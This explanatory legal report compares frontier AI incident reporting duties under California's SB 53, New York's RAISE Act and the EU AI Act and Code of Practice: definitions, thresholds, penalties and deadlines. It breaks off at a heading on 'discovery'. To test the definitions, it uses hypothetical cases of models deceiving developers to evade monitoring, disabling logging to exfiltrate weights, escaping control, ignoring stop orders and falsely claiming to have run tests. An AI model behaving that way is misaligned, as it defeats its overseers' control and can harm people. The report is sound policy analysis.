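# Critical safety incident reporting in California, New York and the European Union, and whether its definitions are converging

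## What are frontier AI incident reporting duties, and whom do they bind?

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority that a certain kind of harmful or dangerous event has happened. Airlines, hospitals and companies that lose personal data have had such duties for decades. Lawmakers have recently imposed similar duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, which are the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

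California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply. The two states define the reportable event, a "critical safety incident", in nearly identical words. The EU uses a different term, "serious incident", and has its own definition. Whether these definitions are converging depends partly on the kind of legal instrument that contains each one and on which companies have to apply it.

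### What the duty is for

An incident report describes a single event after it has happened. Most rules for frontier developers concern what a company plans or publishes before anything has gone wrong. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it requires a transparency report with each new model. The state's incident reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the event involved use of the model inside the developer's own company.

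AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, opens with findings that give the California legislature's reasons for requiring reporting. The legislature found that timely reporting keeps authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and lets the government monitor, assess and respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but the legislature found that not all of them reported enough, or comparably enough, to protect the public, so it made reporting mandatory and standardized.

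Under these findings, a report serves two purposes. It warns officials, which is useful only if they receive it while they can still act. It also adds to a record of incidents, which can be done later, but the record needs enough entries to show a pattern. New York's findings repeat most of California's language but say only that reporting helps the government "monitor effectively", and omit the words about assessing and responding. Findings create no duties, so the omission doesn't change what a developer must do.

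In both states, incident reports go to the government and are exempt from public records laws. Officials must instead produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information, beginning in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

### The two state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and is the only one of the two state laws that already requires developers to report incidents.

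Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on the condition, as Davis Polk explains, that the legislature pass amendments she had agreed with its leaders. Those amendments repealed and replaced the original article. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Accounts of the bill from 2025 may therefore describe provisions that never took effect.

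Developers do not have to report incidents to New York before 1 January 2027, but the state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A new office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS) will run the system.

### Which companies count as frontier developers

California and New York use the same two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. A foundation model has broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses. It is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) integer or floating-point operations, which are steps of arithmetic. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or has started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500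 million in the preceding calendar year.

Some details widen these categories. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can exceed the threshold after its original training run ends. A company that begins a training run intending to exceed the threshold is a frontier developer even before it has a finished model. Because revenue includes that of affiliates, a small laboratory inside a large corporate group counts as large.

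Most businesses that use AI fall outside both laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says New York's definition excludes companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other people's models. The status of companies that retrain someone else's model is less certain. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises that fine-tuning and material modifications need a closer look. This seems right, because the rule for counting operations refers to changes a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model".

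New York's law is also limited to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts academic research at accredited New York universities, as well as Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. SB 53 has neither the territorial limit nor the university exemption, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. The territorial limit probably excludes very few models that are sold across the United States.

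### Who must report, and who can be fined

SB 53's reporting clause begins "a frontier developer shall report", with no mention of revenue. But only large frontier developers face a civil penalty for failing to report. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

Accounts of the RAISE Act disagree on whether incident reporting binds frontier developers generally or only large ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the whole law as applying to large frontier developers. Governor Hochul's signing announcement, in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, presents incident reporting as a duty of "large AI developers". The National Law Review article applies the reporting duty to frontier developers generally, and limits only the registration and safety framework requirements to large ones.

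The wording of the law supports the broader reading. The reporting clause in the Assembly's version of the amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also begins "a frontier developer shall report". IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an insurance-industry commentary that restates the codified sections, has the same words. A neighboring clause in the same section requires only "a large frontier developer" to provide regular summaries of internal-use risk, so the omission of "large" from the reporting clause seems deliberate.

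The narrower accounts do reflect who faces civil penalties. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but only from large frontier developers. The Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations. In both states, then, a smaller frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty for that failure.

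How much this gap matters depends on how many companies fall into it. A developer would need the means for a training run of more than 10^26 operations but have had no more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A start-up funded by investors could fit that description, and its model could be as capable as a larger rival's. Gluck writes that neither law "is scoped to apply to small developers" but also notes that some obligations apply regardless of revenue. Both statements hold if "small" has its everyday meaning, because ordinary small businesses can't afford that much computing.

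California's whistleblower rules partly remedy this. A frontier developer of any size may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing incident risk if they tell the Attorney General, with reasonable cause, that the company has violated the Act. Such an employee could therefore tell the state about a concealed incident even if the penalty clause does not cover the company. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

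New York requires a register of large frontier developers, which California does not. These developers must file a disclosure statement covering their ownership and contact details, and DFS can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false. The DFS office must also publish a list of the companies that have filed. Smaller frontier developers will have to report incidents but won't appear on the list, so New York officials may have to learn about them by other means. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review article.

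### What "catastrophic risk" means

Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws depend on a further term, catastrophic risk. California and New York define it in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

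- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes some risks even if they are foreseeable and material. It excludes risk from information in a model's output if that information is already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under a separate clause in each law, a fall in the value of equity is not property damage.

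Any part of the definition can determine whether an event is covered. If a criminal uses a model to break into a bank's systems and directs it at every stage, the break-in is a cyberattack, but because a human supervised it, it does not obviously fall within the second kind of conduct. A model that escapes from a test environment has evaded its developer's control, but the event involves a catastrophic risk in the legal sense only if there was also a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the scale the law sets.

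Which losses count also depends on the wording. A $2 billion drop in a company's stock market value after an attack would not count. Destroyed data might, since both laws define property to include intangible property. A hundred thefts of $20 million each would exceed $1 billion in total, but they would count only if they arose from a "single incident", a phrase that neither law defines.

### How the European layers fit together

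The EU's duty comes from the AI Act, a regulation adopted in June 2024 that applies directly in every member state. Article 55 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. This category is for the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in it when its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test. A model can therefore fall under the European duty even when its developer has no reporting duty in California or New York.

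The Code of Practice of July 2025 is subordinate to the Act and optional. Its Safety and Security chapter, which covers only systemic-risk models, sets out procedures for meeting the general duty. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may follow the Code or show compliance with the Act by other suitable means. A company that declines to sign gives up a ready-made way to show compliance but must still report serious incidents.

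The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which had all signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers incident reporting. Meta had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so it has to satisfy Article 55 in some other way for any systemic-risk model it offers in the EU.

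The European duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, which gave providers a year to work out their procedures with the AI Office. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

Fines can be much larger in the European Union than in California or New York. The Act allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first failure to report in either state. The Code has no fines of its own, because the binding obligation is in the Act.

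| Instrument | Adopted | In effect | Who must report | Maximum penalty for failing to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Any frontier developer | $1 million per violation, large frontier developers only |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed 19 December 2025; final version signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Any frontier developer, for models with a New York connection | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large frontier developers only |
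| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | June 2024 | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Every provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter (EU) | July 2025 | On signature | Signatories with systemic-risk models | None of its own |

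## Which events must be reported under each regime?

The California and New York laws list the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Three cover only events that have already done harm, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, whether or not harm follows. The EU defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to any of four listed harms. Developers must therefore report some events only to the two states and others only to the EU.

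### The four kinds of critical safety incident

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, each of the following is a critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates (copies out) a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
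- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring", outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers without the developer's safeguards. Even so, theft of the weights is not by itself a critical safety incident, because the weights clause applies only if death or bodily injury follows. One injured person is enough, and the injury doesn't have to be serious. If the theft leads only to financial damage, however large, the developer doesn't have to report it under this clause.

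This makes the clause hard to apply. Someone the developer can't identify may cause the injury months after the theft, using a copy the developer can't monitor. The developer would know about the theft long before it could know that the theft had become reportable, and it might never learn of the injury.

Only the clause on catastrophic harm can cover an incident that causes nothing but property loss. It depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. The wording leaves unclear how much harm must occur. Suppose a model gives a group expert help in releasing a pathogen, and health officials contain the outbreak after ten people fall ill. The release created a foreseeable risk of far more than 50 casualties, and some harm resulted. But a risk that more than 50 people will die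 or be seriously injured arguably materializes only when that many do. On that reading, the developer would not have to report.

The stricter reading seems to fit the words better, because the clause refers to the materialization of the risk and not merely to harm connected with it. The looser reading would make the clause more useful as a warning, since it would cover attacks that failed to reach their full scale. A developer in this position would have to choose between the readings before the reporting deadline.

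SB 53 does not define "loss of control". Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, which suggests a model that gets around restrictions. Loss of control could be broader and might include an accident in which engineers can't shut down an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions). As with stolen weights, the clause covers an incident that injures even one person, but not one that only damages property, such as an agent escaping and wiping a company's servers.

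### Deception without harm

The deception clause requires no death, injury or loss, but it has several other conditions. The model must have deceived its own developer, not only a customer, and the deception must have served to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A false answer to the developer about history wouldn't qualify.

The exception for evaluations covers tests "designed to elicit this behavior", such as those developers often build to find out whether a model will deceive them. It would make little sense to report every positive result from these tests as an incident. The exception does not obviously apply if a model deceives its developer during a test with a different purpose, such as measuring programming or hacking skill. It does not apply to deception during training or ordinary work.

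The hardest condition to apply is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring the increase. A coding assistant that falsely claims to have run tests has deceived its developer, and perhaps avoided a check on its work, but this is weak evidence of a risk to more than 50 lives. A model that disables logging so that it can copy its weights to an outside server comes much closer to meeting the condition. For cases in between, the developer usually has the only full record of what happened and makes the first judgment about whether to report, so this clause, which covers the most events before any harm occurs, also leaves the most to the developer's discretion.

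### A second definition in California's law

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident a second time, more broadly, in the whistleblower rules it added to California's Labor Code. This definition lists the same four kinds of incident, but it covers all foundation models, not just frontier models. Its clause on model weights also includes damage to or loss of property, so the theft that led to bank robberies would count.

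The wider definition determines which employees the whistleblower chapter protects as responsible for incident risk. It doesn't expand the duty to report. For example, an employee whose job is to prevent financial losses from stolen model weights may be protected, even though the company would not have to report such a loss to the state.

### How New York's wording differs

New York's enacted definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), uses the same words as California's reporting definition, in the same order, except that it adds "or" before the deception clause. The addition does not change the meaning, because both lists begin with "any of the following". The other differences are only in presentation, as New York labels the items with letters instead of numbers, uses semicolons instead of periods, and starts each item in lower case.

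The definitions of catastrophic risk match almost as closely. New York spells out "fifty", omits the figure in parentheses after "one billion dollars", and adds an "or" to each of the definition's two lists. The definitions of foundation model, frontier model, model weight and property differ only in an added "and", punctuation and cross-references.

New York's law adds a definition of "person", which SB 53's chapter on frontier models lacks. The definition covers individuals, companies and many other bodies, ending with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". Because a frontier developer is a "person" who trains a frontier model, a government agency that trained one would appear to fall outside New York's law. This affects who has to report, but it doesn't change what counts as an incident.

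Some differences outside the definitions could still lead to different reports. California encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) has no such provision. New York's duty to report can arise when a developer knows enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, while California's refers to "discovering" one. If a developer had good but incomplete evidence that stolen weights had led to an injury, New York's duty would clearly apply, but California's might not apply until the developer had confirmed the connection.

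New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, according to the text from the New York State Legislature. SB 53 has no equivalent. The provision matters mainly in disputes over blame, and it does not excuse the developer from reporting. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) allows the DFS office to consider extra reporting requirements, including information after a critical safety incident, so New York could require more detail than California while keeping the same definition.

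Secondary accounts don't always preserve the wording. Gluck correctly describes the two incident definitions as identical, but her comparison chart adds "loss of property" to California's loss-of-control clause, where neither of California's definitions has those words. The chart also uses "foundation model" in the weights and deception clauses, as the whistleblower definition does, and lists a "demonstrable evidence" requirement for the RAISE Act that the enacted text doesn't contain. Because of the added property wording, a company relying on the chart would conclude that it had to report an escaped agent that destroyed property without hurting anyone, which the loss-of-control clause doesn't require in either state.

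### The four harms in the EU's definition

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an event is a serious incident if an AI system malfunctions or is involved in an incident, and this leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
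- infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or to the environment.

The definition refers to AI systems, but the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models, which other companies often build into their own products. *Recital 115*, an introductory passage that helps to explain the law, describes the duty as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A provider may therefore have to report harm that occurred through another company's product.

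The most detailed official reading of the definition is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). It is for providers of high-risk AI systems, a separate legal category that includes some recruitment and credit-scoring systems. The draft expressly excludes the duty on general-purpose models and doesn't bind their providers, but both duties use the same definition, so it is a reasonable guide to how the Commission understands the wording. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* similarly advises companies with both duties to align their reporting processes where possible.

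The European Commission treats an incident as the cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. Indirect causes also count. In one of the Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result, and the patient is harmed. The Commission would count only harm from a system's intended use or "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and would exclude harm from users' unexpected mistakes. This limit is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose.

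Under the EU's definition, serious harm to one person's health is enough. The draft's examples include a life-threatening illness, a hospital stay and a serious psychological disease. The states use the term "bodily injury", which doesn't have to be serious but probably doesn't cover psychological harm by itself. A more important difference is how the harm comes about. If a patient dies because a doctor followed a model's mistaken advice, the EU's definition can apply, but the states' definition ordinarily would not, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model and the death toll is far below the catastrophic threshold.

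The infrastructure category covers only irreversible disruption. The Commission's examples include damage that requires physical rebuilding, the permanent loss of essential records, and the disabling of a substation that would take years to replace. A cyberattack that cut off a city's power for two days but left the equipment intact would probably not qualify under this category, but it could still be a serious incident if someone died during the blackout.

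Article 3(49) doesn't use the word "serious" for infringements of fundamental rights, so read literally, it could cover a single minor infringement. The Commission proposes a narrower reading. Providers would report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights). The Commission says authorities would otherwise receive many reports that needed no action. Its examples of reportable infringements include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Neither state law has a similar category.

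The EU sets no minimum sum for harm to property. The draft's main test is whether the damage leaves the property unusable for its intended purpose. The cost of repair or loss of value should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price, but it is not decisive. The main test works for a wrecked machine but is hard to apply to stolen money. A footnote also makes monetary value relevant to whether harm is serious, and the main text does the same for the effect on people's livelihoods. Both points support treating a large financial loss as serious, but they don't establish that lost money counts as harm to property.

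The environmental part of the category has no direct counterpart in California or New York. The Commission refers to contamination and disruption of ecosystems, and would consider how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it can be reversed. Under the state laws, pollution would be reportable only if it also caused death, injury or property damage of the required kind.

### Does the Code of Practice cover more?

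The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets reporting deadlines according to what a model's involvement led to. Most of the outcomes come directly from Article 3(49), but the Code adds "a serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself.

Taken alone, this wording covers a theft of weights that hurts nobody. The Code's glossary defines exfiltration as the model or an unauthorized actor accessing or transferring the weights from secure storage, and it doesn't require injury or damage. The Code also directs signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Officials trying to prevent the misuse of a stolen model would want to know about the theft before anyone uses the model.

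The same glossary also provides an argument against this reading, because it says that where the Code uses a term defined in Article 3 of the Act, the Act's definition prevails over any competing interpretation. "Serious incident" is one of those terms, and the Code's reporting commitment applies to serious incidents. A breach that caused none of the harms in Article 3(49) would therefore not have to be reported. The breach category would still serve a purpose, because it would shorten the deadline for reporting a breach that also caused, for example, serious damage to property. The Code also requires each report to identify "the resulting harm and the victim or affected group", which fits better with a duty limited to harmful events.

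The Act's structure also supports the narrower reading. Article 55, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the duty to report serious incidents separately from the duty to protect a model's cybersecurity. The fuller copy of Recital 115 from DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, mentions accidental leakage and model theft only in connection with cybersecurity protection. A company can breach its duty to protect the weights without having had a serious incident.

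The narrower reading seems legally stronger, especially in a dispute over a fine, because the binding obligation is in the Act. But in practice the Commission relies heavily on the Code. On 4 November 2025 it published a reporting template whose fields follow the Code's reporting commitment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). A signatory that did not report a serious theft to the AI Office would be relying on one sentence in a glossary, despite an explicit entry in the list of deadlines. Reporting would be safer, particularly because under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A developer that had not signed the Code would have a better case for not reporting.

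There is only a weak argument that stealing weights also counts as serious harm to property under Article 3(49), because a thief who copies weights leaves the original usable, and usability is central to the Commission's draft test. The argument would be stronger if an attacker corrupted the weights or destroyed the only copy. Separately, an attack that exposed personal data on a large scale might infringe EU data protection obligations.

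### Five invented events

The table applies the definitions to five invented events. In each, a frontier developer has signed the Code, and its model falls within New York's territorial limit and the EU's systemic-risk category. The RAISE Act column shows the requirements from 1 January 2027.

| Event | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, Article 3(49) | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No. The weights clause requires death or injury | No, for the same reason | Probably not. None of the four harms has occurred | Arguably yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
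| An agent escapes control, and its actions lead to a patient's death | Yes, if the loss of control caused the death | Yes, on the same condition | Yes. Indirect causes count | Yes |
| A model in ordinary internal use hides its actions from monitoring | Yes, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, on the same condition | No, unless one of the four harms follows | No, unless a listed outcome follows |
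| A model carries out a $200 million fraud | Probably not. The loss is below $1 billion | Probably not, for the same reason | Unclear. Lost money may not be harm to property | Unclear, though a serious cybersecurity breach could make it reportable |
| A hiring tool built on a model systematically rejects applicants of one ethnicity | No | No | Yes, if it infringes EU obligations on a large scale | Yes, on the same condition |

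Only the patient's death clearly falls within all three regimes, and even then, how the death came about could matter. Suppose the agent kept running after the hospital ordered it to stop and altered medication records, and a nurse then gave a patient the wrong dose. The EU's definition expressly includes indirect causes, while the state definitions require loss of control "causing" death and don't mention indirect ones. Under the state definitions, a developer could argue that the nurse's decision caused the death, although this seems a poor reason not to report when the altered records led to that decision.

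The model that hides its actions is reportable only in California and New York. The Code's glossary defines deception to include behavior that evades oversight, but deception is not among the outcomes for which the Code sets reporting deadlines. The event might be what the Code calls a near miss, in which a serious incident was possible but did not happen. A near miss does not itself require an incident report, but signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss can require them to reassess their safety framework. If they then update the framework, they must give the AI Office access to the new version, so the Office might learn of the problem indirectly.

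The $200 million fraud falls below the $1 billion threshold, although it is the right kind of event. The definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by false pretense that a model commits without meaningful human supervision. Under the looser reading of the catastrophic harm clause, the fraud could still qualify if it would foreseeably have taken more than $1 billion had the bank not stopped it. The deception clause could also apply if the model hid the fraud from its developer's monitoring, but the developer would then be reporting the deception and the risk it revealed, not the loss.

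The developer of the model behind the hiring tool may be the last to find out about the discrimination, because another company built the tool and the rejected applicants may not know that it used AI. To address this, the Code requires signatories to review sources such as police reports, media reports and social media, and to make it easier for users and companies that build on their models to report relevant information. Article 3(49) covers the infringement whether or not the developer has signed the Code, but one that hasn't signed would need its own way of finding out about it.

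### Realized harm and potential harm

Researchers commonly compare incident definitions by whether they require harm to have already occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides existing definitions into two groups on this basis. The first covers only realized harm and includes the definitions used by the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The second also covers events that could have caused harm. It includes the definition used by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, which accepts an alleged "harm or near harm event".

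California's definition belongs partly to each group. Three of its clauses require harm, and only the deception clause is about risk. Sidhu and colleagues recognize this mixture and observe that a risk clause determines whether an event that precedes harm is reportable. New York's definition has the same mixture because it uses the same wording.

The EU's definition is much closer to the OECD's than to California's. The OECD separately defines a "serious AI incident", and the European Commission quotes this definition in its draft guidance. It lists nearly the same harms as Article 3(49), but the OECD's list also includes serious harm to communities and serious breaches of obligations that protect labor and intellectual property rights. The OECD requires a violation of rights to be serious. Article 3(49) omits the word "serious", but the Commission's draft in effect restores that requirement.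 The Commission also writes that it seeks to align incident monitoring under the Act with the OECD's framework wherever possible. The OECD uses a different term, "AI hazard", for events that could cause harm but have not.

The definitions therefore suggest two alignments, one between California and New York and the other between the EU and the OECD. The Code's breach category brings the EU somewhat closer to requiring reports before harm occurs, but it covers security failures, while California and New York require such reports for deception.

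The line between potential and realized harm also depends on which harm a law addresses. Under SB 53, a theft of weights is only a possible first step toward death or injury, while under the wider reading of the Code, the breach is itself the harm, so the same theft is already a complete incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this boundary among the field's open problems, along with whether to standardize definitions and how to count repeated failures of the same model. The Code partly addresses counting by letting a signatory combine several similar serious incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period. The state laws have no equivalent rule.

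The deception clause also differs from a general duty to report near misses. If police recovered a model's stolen weights just before the thief could use them in an attack, that near miss would not count as a critical safety incident. But if a model hid its actions from its developer in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report it even if nobody had come close to being hurt.

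## How soon must a developer report, and to whom?

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York will give them 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice allows between two and 15 days for a serious incident, depending on the harm. These periods start at different moments, so a developer has to establish what it knew and when.

### The deadlines and what starts them

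In California, reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. In New York, they go to the Department of Financial Services (DFS), and in the EU, to the AI Office.

| Rule | Deadline | Starting moment | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Cal OES |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that one has | DFS |
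| SB 53 and RAISE Act, imminent danger | 24 hours | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| Code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | AI Office |
| Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same | AI Office |
| Code, death | 10 days | The same | AI Office |
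| Code, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | The same | AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 55, for providers outside the Code | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | AI Office |

SB 53's 15-day reporting period has one starting point, "discovering the critical safety incident". The reporting section, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, doesn't define discovery.

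New York's reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred "or" when it has facts supporting a reasonable belief that one has. The better reading is that the period runs from whichever comes first, although the wording alone might allow the later moment. A developer that determines that an incident has occurred will already have facts supporting a reasonable belief, so if it could always wait for the determination, the words about reasonable belief would have no effect. The National Law Review article gives consistent advice, telling companies to consider whether they have a reasonable belief while they investigate and not to assume that a report can wait for final confirmation.

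Under DFS's existing cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, the 72 hours start only when the company determines that an incident has occurred. Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, a trade association's guide for insurance agencies, explains that an agency makes this determination when, for example, its technical staff confirm a hack. A company that delays its conclusion therefore also delays its deadline. The RAISE Act leaves less room for delay because its 72 hours can start before anyone in the company has reached a formal conclusion.

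The Code's reporting periods start when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. In the text by Samwald and colleagues, the duty also applies if signatories "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm, a standard close to New York's. The periods are probably in calendar days, since the Code specifies "business days" for a different deadline. Signatories can exceed them only "in exceptional circumstances", which the Code doesn't define.

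A provider that hasn't signed the Code must report "without undue delay" rather than by a fixed deadline, but this doesn't necessarily give it more time. If its model disabled a power station, it would struggle to justify waiting ten days when signatories have only two. The Code recognizes that small and medium-sized companies may receive exemptions from some reporting commitments.

### The 24-hour rule

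California and New York use the same words for their shortest deadline. When an incident carries "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", a developer that learns of the danger must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The developer must decide which authority is appropriate. If an agent escapes control and interferes with a hospital in Chicago, the local police or health authorities may be able to protect patients, while Cal OES and DFS could do much less.

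The 24-hour period starts when the developer discovers the danger, whether or not it has finished investigating the incident. An injury that has already happened doesn't start the period unless someone is still at risk. If engineers have shut the model down and nobody else is in danger, only the ordinary deadline applies.

The 24-hour rule also requires a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds require harm to have occurred. Suppose a developer learns that a thief plans to use stolen model weights in an attack the next morning. Lives are at risk, but the theft hasn't yet killed or injured anyone, so the rule doesn't apply. Neither statute requires the developer to call the police, though it would have every reason to do so and other laws might require it. The rule does cover incidents that have injured someone and still threaten others, and it can also cover a model deceiving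 its developer if the deception creates an immediate danger.

The statutes are less clear about whether an emergency disclosure replaces the ordinary report. Each makes the longer deadline "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could mean that a developer that has called the police need not also file the ordinary report. That would be odd, because Cal OES and DFS must review developers' reports and prepare annual summaries of the incidents, and their records could then omit the most dangerous ones. The two duties also have different recipients. It is therefore safer for a developer to assume that it owes both.

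### A worked example

Suppose an agent that operates warehouse machinery ignores an order to stop, and a worker goes to the hospital with a crushed hand. The developer of the agent's model has signed the Code, and all three regimes cover the model. At 09:00 on Monday 11 January 2027, the warehouse operator sends the developer an account of the accident and some of the agent's logs. At 14:00 on Thursday 14 January, the developer's engineers confirm that they had lost control of the model and that this caused the injury.

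The table gives each due date twice, first assuming that Monday's facts were enough to start the period, and then assuming that it started only with Thursday's confirmation. For periods measured in days, day one is the day after the starting moment.

| Report | Period starts Monday at 09:00 | Period starts Thursday at 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate authority, if someone is still in imminent danger | Tuesday 12 January, 09:00 | Friday 15 January, 14:00 |
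| DFS | Thursday 14 January, 09:00 | Sunday 17 January, 14:00 |
| Cal OES | Tuesday 26 January | Friday 29 January |
| AI Office, for serious harm to health | Tuesday 26 January | Friday 29 January |
| AI Office, if the worker dies | Thursday 21 January | Sunday 24 January |
| AI Office, if the event is also a serious cybersecurity breach | Saturday 16 January | Tuesday 19 January |
| AI Office, if it also seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | Wednesday 13 January | Saturday 16 January |

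If Monday's facts established a reasonable belief, the developer's report to DFS was due five hours before its engineers finished their work. Whether they did depends on how good the evidence was. An anonymous social media post about a robot accident probably wouldn't be enough, but the operator's account and the agent's logs together probably would. If the account arrived on Monday but the logs only on Tuesday at 16:00, the developer could reasonably count from Tuesday and report by Friday at 16:00.

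The confirmation matters less in the European Union. By Monday the developer probably suspected with reasonable likelihood that its model had led to the injury, so the safer date for its report to the AI Office is 26 January. By coincidence, this is also the earlier of California's two possible dates.

The Code's wording is hard to apply if the harm gets worse, because the ten days for reporting a death run from when the developer learns of the model's involvement, not from when it learns of the death. If the worker died from an infection on 20 January, a developer counting from Monday would have only one day left to report. If the worker died on 25 January, the ten days would already have ended. A developer could hardly have missed a deadline for reporting a death that hadn't happened, so it would be sensible to report at once and explain the timing, perhaps relying on the exception for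 exceptional circumstances.

### When does a developer "discover" an incident?

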